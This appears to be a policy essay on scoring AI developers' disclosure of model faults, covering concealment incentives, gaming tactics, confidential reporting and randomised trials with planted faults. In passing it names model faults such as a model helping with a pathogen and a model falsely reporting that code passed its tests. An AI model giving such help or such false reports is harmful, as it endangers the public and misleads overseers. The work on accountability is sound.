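The weights' relative sizes matter more than their exact values. The credit for reporting a fault must be at least as large as the safety deduction for that fault, or reporting it will lower the developer's total. The 5-point credit is enough here because every fault takes 4 points off the safety grade. A real safety grade would take off more for help with a pathogen than for a false report that code had passed its tests, so 5 points might not make up for the worst faults. The rater could raise the credit for every fault, but developers would then also gain more from reporting trivial ones.

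Coverage gets the most points because a rater can check it without knowing what the developer knew. It also limits how much a developer gains by not looking for faults. A developer that doesn't know about a fault can't lose 20 points for concealing it, but it loses 3.5 points for each required test it skips.

### Three developers under three rules

As before, Alder has published 18 of the 20 required test results, 15 of them favourable, and Birch has published eight, all favourable. Birch reports no faults. Alder has six to report, three revealed by its unfavourable tests and three found through its own searches.

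A third developer, Cedar, ran the same tests and searches as Alder and found the same six faults. It reports the three that the required tests revealed, because leaving any out would look suspicious. It does not report the other three, including its model's help with a pathogen.

| | Alder | Cedar | Birch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults found | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Faults reported | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Place if each reported fault costs a mark | Last | Second | First |
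| Place if publishing a report earns a mark | Tied | Tied | Tied |
| Disclosure grade under the proposed rule | 93 | 78 | 28 |
| Safety grade under the proposed rule | 63–73 | 75–85 | 40–100 |
| Disclosure grade if Cedar's secret comes out | 93 | 18 | 28 |
| Safety grade if Cedar's secret comes out | 63–73 | 63–73 | 40–100 |

Counting reported faults ranks the three developers in the reverse order of their honesty. Giving credit for publishing a report doesn't distinguish them, because Birch can publish one that lists no faults. Only the proposed disclosure grade ranks Alder first.

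Cedar still has the better safety grade until someone discovers its three hidden faults. No scoring rule can fix that, because the rater doesn't know about them. Alder can close the gap by repairing its own faults and passing an outside retest, which the rater should arrange quickly so that Alder doesn't lose a season's sales for being honest.

### One grade or two

Good arguments support a single combined grade. Busy purchasing staff may look at only one number, and a developer with two grades will advertise the better one. And in Chaigneau and Sahuguet's rating model, companies work harder when one grade combines effort and quality.

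But a combined grade needs weights, and reasonable weights can reward Cedar for hiding three faults. If the rater counts disclosure and safety equally and uses the bottom of each safety range, Alder gets 78 and Cedar 76.5. If safety gets two thirds of the weight, as many customers would want, Alder gets 73 and Cedar 76, so Cedar finishes first.

The two grades also serve purposes that are hard to combine. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) examines incident reporting in nine industries. Some systems are designed to help people learn from failures, and others to hold companies responsible for them. Few systems do both, because the threat of a penalty discourages the reports needed for learning. A safety grade has to fall when a model is dangerous. If the disclosure grade falls with it, developers have less reason to tell the rater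 about the danger.

The advertising problem is easier to solve. The rater can license its name and logo only to developers that print both grades together, and purchasing offices can set a minimum for each grade.

### When concealment still pays

Whether Cedar reports its three hidden faults depends on the disclosure condition, which compares the cost of reporting with the expected cost of getting caught. Suppose each point on either grade is worth $1 million to Cedar. Reporting the faults would cost it $20 million outside the rating and $12 million through a lower safety grade, but earn it $15 million through a higher disclosure grade, for a net cost of $17 million. If Cedar doesn't report the faults and they come out anyway, it loses $60 million outside the rating, $60 million through a lower disclosure grade and $12 million through a lower safety grade, a total of $132 million.

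| Chance that the faults come out | Cost of reporting | Expected cost of concealing | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 17 | 2.6 | Conceal, saving 14.4 |
| 10% | 17 | 13.2 | Conceal, saving 3.8 |
| 20% | 17 | 26.4 | Report, saving 9.4 |
| 30% | 17 | 39.6 | Report, saving 22.6 |

Cedar gains by concealing whenever the chance of exposure is below about 13%. The credit for prompt reports helps, since the threshold would be 24% without it. But if admitting the pathogen fault would cost Cedar $60 million outside the rating instead of $20 million, the threshold rises to 43%. EPA's data show the same pattern, with leniency first bringing in the confessions that cost little.

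Heavier deductions would hardly help. Doubling the deduction to 40 points per fault would bring Cedar's total deduction to 120 points, but it has only 78 to lose, so the threshold would fall only from 13% to 11%. Access to records would help much more. An assessor that checked 100 of Cedar's 400 test records at random would have a 58% chance of finding at least one of the three hidden faults, and would then presumably look for the others. That is enough to make Cedar report even the expensive fault.

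### Ways to game the rule

Because credit is capped, Cedar could report three trivial faults alongside its three real ones, collect the full 30 points and still hide the rest. Pfaff and colleagues raised the similar possibility that some companies report minor violations to EPA to distract officials from major ones. They compare the agency to a prosecutor who has less time for homicides because she has to answer every petty confession. They had no direct evidence that companies were doing this, but their method would help a rater detect it. If the faults a developer reports are much milder than those outsiders find in the same model, the developer is probably choosing which faults to report. The rater can also publish a minimum level of seriousness and give no credit for faults below it.

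Splitting one fault into many has a similar effect. Of about 600 self-reported violations described in an EPA newsletter, 511 were missing notices about batteries at 229 GTE sites. An AI developer could likewise report the same jailbreak once for each language it works in. The rater should count by cause, treating all the problems that a single repair would fix as one fault. It has to count withheld faults the same way, or developers will split the faults they report and merge the ones they hid.

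Timing is harder to police. A developer could know about a fault for months, hear that a journalist is asking questions, and report it the day before the story appears. The EPA refuses the discount if someone else was about to find the violation. The rater can apply the same rule by asking when the developer learned of the fault and when an outsider first contacted the developer about it, then checking both dates against records made at the time. A developer that repeatedly files reports a few days before bad news or an audit is probably waiting to see whether it will get caught.

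Pfaff and colleagues describe a worse version. If EPA inspected a smokestack every December and let companies that confessed keep the money they had saved, a company could switch off its filter every January and "shamefacedly discover" this in November. A developer might similarly release a model with weak safeguards, earn revenue from it, and report the weakness just before the annual rating. The rater could expose this by checking when the developer learned of the fault, if staff had left a written record. The rater can also check how long the model was on sale before the report and ask why ordinary monitoring did not find the fault sooner.

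Vague wording lets a developer claim later that it had already disclosed a defect. For example, "The model may occasionally assist with sensitive requests" would cover almost any failure. Each report should state what the model did, under what conditions, how many times in how many attempts, and which versions are affected. When a new defect is discovered, the rater could show it to a reviewer along with the developer's earlier reports, and ask whether a reader could have expected the defect from those reports. If not, the rater should treat the defect as unreported.

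The rater's own definitions need the same care. Many of the experts interviewed for *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) thought current definitions of dangerous capabilities were too vague. O'Brien and colleagues warn that some companies may then report everything to avoid blame, while others may hold back for fear that no legal protection will cover their reports.

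Finally, a developer can avoid the tests most likely to find defects. Suppose the rater knows that five of the 20 required tests reveal most of the defects in other companies' models. Birch skipped 12 tests. If it had chosen them at random, we would expect them to include about three of those five, and the chance of including all five would be about 5%. If Birch skipped all five, the rater should ask for an explanation.

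The rule gives developers too little reason to search beyond the required tests. Alder found three of its faults through searches that nobody required. It earned 15 points for reporting them and lost 12, and a net gain of 3 points is far too small to make up for the expense of searching or the losses that disclosure causes outside the rating. A developer that cared only about its expected losses would stop at the 20 tests. The list should therefore include a minimum number of hours of open-ended searching by outside testers, which would count towards coverage whatever they find.

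### Faults that are unsafe to publish

Alder can't safely publish the details of its pathogen fault, but it could give them to a government body or an auditor. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a government recipient should be able to keep the information secure, understand it, act on it and remain independent. Few bodies have all four qualities. An auditor may understand the fault best but have no power to act on it, while a security agency may keep secrets well but have little experience with language models.

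Developers may also disclose less to a recipient that can punish them. Wei and Heim think that NASA earned pilots' trust partly because it does not regulate airlines. They add that regulators sometimes avoid asking for incident reports that could make the regulators look bad. An AI reporting office would probably receive more reports if it were separate from the agency that issues fines, although another agency would then need enough information to act on an urgent danger. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a government coordinator that receives the reports and passes the important ones to agencies or companies that can prepare a defence before the public hears of the problem.

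Kolt and colleagues would reward disclosure by sharing reports about risks and safeguards only with developers that contribute their own. Alder would learn about faults its rivals had found, but Birch would have to report something first. Only the government would see commercially sensitive details of how a developer builds and trains its models. This restriction partly addresses the worry that a warning helps rivals catch up, but Kolt and colleagues admit that the two kinds of information overlap, since a method for making a model safer may also reveal how the developer made it more capable.

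IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, a summary of the same paper, lists further protections. The recipient could remove the developer's name from damaging reports. Developers could also pay a bond when they join and get it back in instalments for taking part in good faith. Kolt led the work while at Google DeepMind, and two of the co-authors worked there, which may explain why the proposals give weight to developers' reputations. Kolt and the co-authors may still be right that some developers would not report without such protections.

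Removing names from reports works much better for pilots than for AI developers. Thousands of pilots could have misheard an instruction on a given day, but only a few companies could have trained a model that broke into a well-known website. A developer also can't get a better grade for an anonymous report. The report's recipient could solve this grading problem by sending the rater a receipt confirming that Alder had filed one complete report on time, without describing the fault. The recipient would separately tell the rater how many points to take off Alder's safety grade.

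The receipt should be worth the same 5 points as a public report, but only if the recipient agrees that publication would be dangerous. If developers could decide that themselves, they would report every embarrassing fault in secret and still get full credit. The recipient should review each secret report once a year and publish it when doing so would no longer help attackers, for example because every affected developer has fixed the fault.

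Even with these limits, secrecy keeps outsiders from acting on a fault or checking its severity. When Alder publishes a fault, customers can test for it, rivals can check their own models, and researchers can point out that it is worse than Alder thinks. When the report is confidential, everyone depends on the recipient's judgment. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that developers already grade the severity of jailbreaks themselves, often by unpublished criteria, and have a motive to play them down. They want an independent clearinghouse to apply one standard, warn all affected companies at once, and publish how many jailbreaks each model had, how serious they were and how long repairs took. Those figures would restore some public checking without revealing the methods. A second body could also reread a random sample of the confidential reports to see whether the clearinghouse was too lenient.

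Legal protection might encourage reporting more than any of these arrangements. If a safe harbour cut Cedar's outside cost of reporting from $20 million to $10 million, Cedar would report whenever the probability of detection was above 5%, rather than 13%. The protection should cover the act of reporting, so that lawyers could not use the report as evidence, but the developer should remain liable for harm the fault caused. Otherwise a developer could release a dangerous model, report the danger and leave the victims to pay.

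### Testing whether the rule works

A rater that adopts this rule will want to know whether the rule changes what developers report. To find out, the rater needs evidence about the faults that developers did not report, and it can get some by planting faults itself. A rising number of reports isn't enough evidence, since EPA also had plenty of reports.

With the developer's agreement, an independent team could secretly alter a test copy of a model so that it misbehaves in a known way, then give the copy to the developer's testers at an unannounced time. The copy would never reach users. Suppose the team plants 20 faults across several developers over a year, and the testers find 12 and report 9 of those through the normal channel. The team would then estimate that developers find 60% of faults and report 75% of the ones they find. Outsiders normally can't learn either share from a model card.

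The estimates would be rough, because with only 12 faults found, the true reporting rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 43% to 95%. Developers might also behave better because they know that some faults are planted. That could be useful in itself, since testers who can't tell planted faults from real ones have to treat both as though someone is watching. But if staff guess which faults are planted, they will readily report them, because admitting to someone else's fault does them no harm. The results are therefore a more reliable measure of how well developers search for faults than of how honestly they report them.

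Faults that outsiders discover later are a better test of honesty, because they are real and expensive to admit. Suppose Alder reports six faults, and an outside team that has not read its model card finds ten, three of which are on Alder's list. Alder had reported three of the ten, or 30%. If that share holds for the whole model, Alder's six reports imply about 20 faults in all:

estimated faults = faults reported × faults outsiders found ÷ faults on both lists = 6 × 10 ÷ 3 = 20

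Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake from two catches. It probably underestimates the total here, because both teams will tend to find the easiest faults, but a rater can still follow the share over time. If the rule works, outsiders should find fewer faults that the developer had not reported, and an assessor with access should find fewer unreported faults that the developer knew about. The rater can also check whether a high disclosure grade in one year predicts that outsiders and assessors will find fewer of these faults the next.

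An improvement might have a cause other than the rule, such as a new law or a scandal. To isolate the rule's effect, the rater could introduce it in stages and choose at random which developers start first. Toffel and Short could compare hundreds of facilities with thousands of others, while a rater of leading AI developers may have only nine companies. That is enough to detect a very large effect, but probably not a moderate one. There are 126 ways to choose four companies out of nine, so if all four early starters improved more than all five others, the result would be unlikely to be due to luck.

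The rater could get more comparisons by staggering types of fault as well. For example, it could draw lots to decide which developers start with cyberattacks and which with biological weapons, then switch them six months later. With nine developers and four types of fault, it would have 36 cases to compare, but they would not be independent, because a company that improves its testing for one type may also improve it for the others, which would make the rule look less effective than it is.

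Before the trial, the rater should decide and publish what would count as failure. It could reasonably say the rule has failed if developers report more defects but milder ones, while outsiders find as many serious unreported defects as before. In that case, developers would be treating the rule much as polluters treated EPA's discount, and the rater should give less credit for reports and put more effort into getting access to developers' records.
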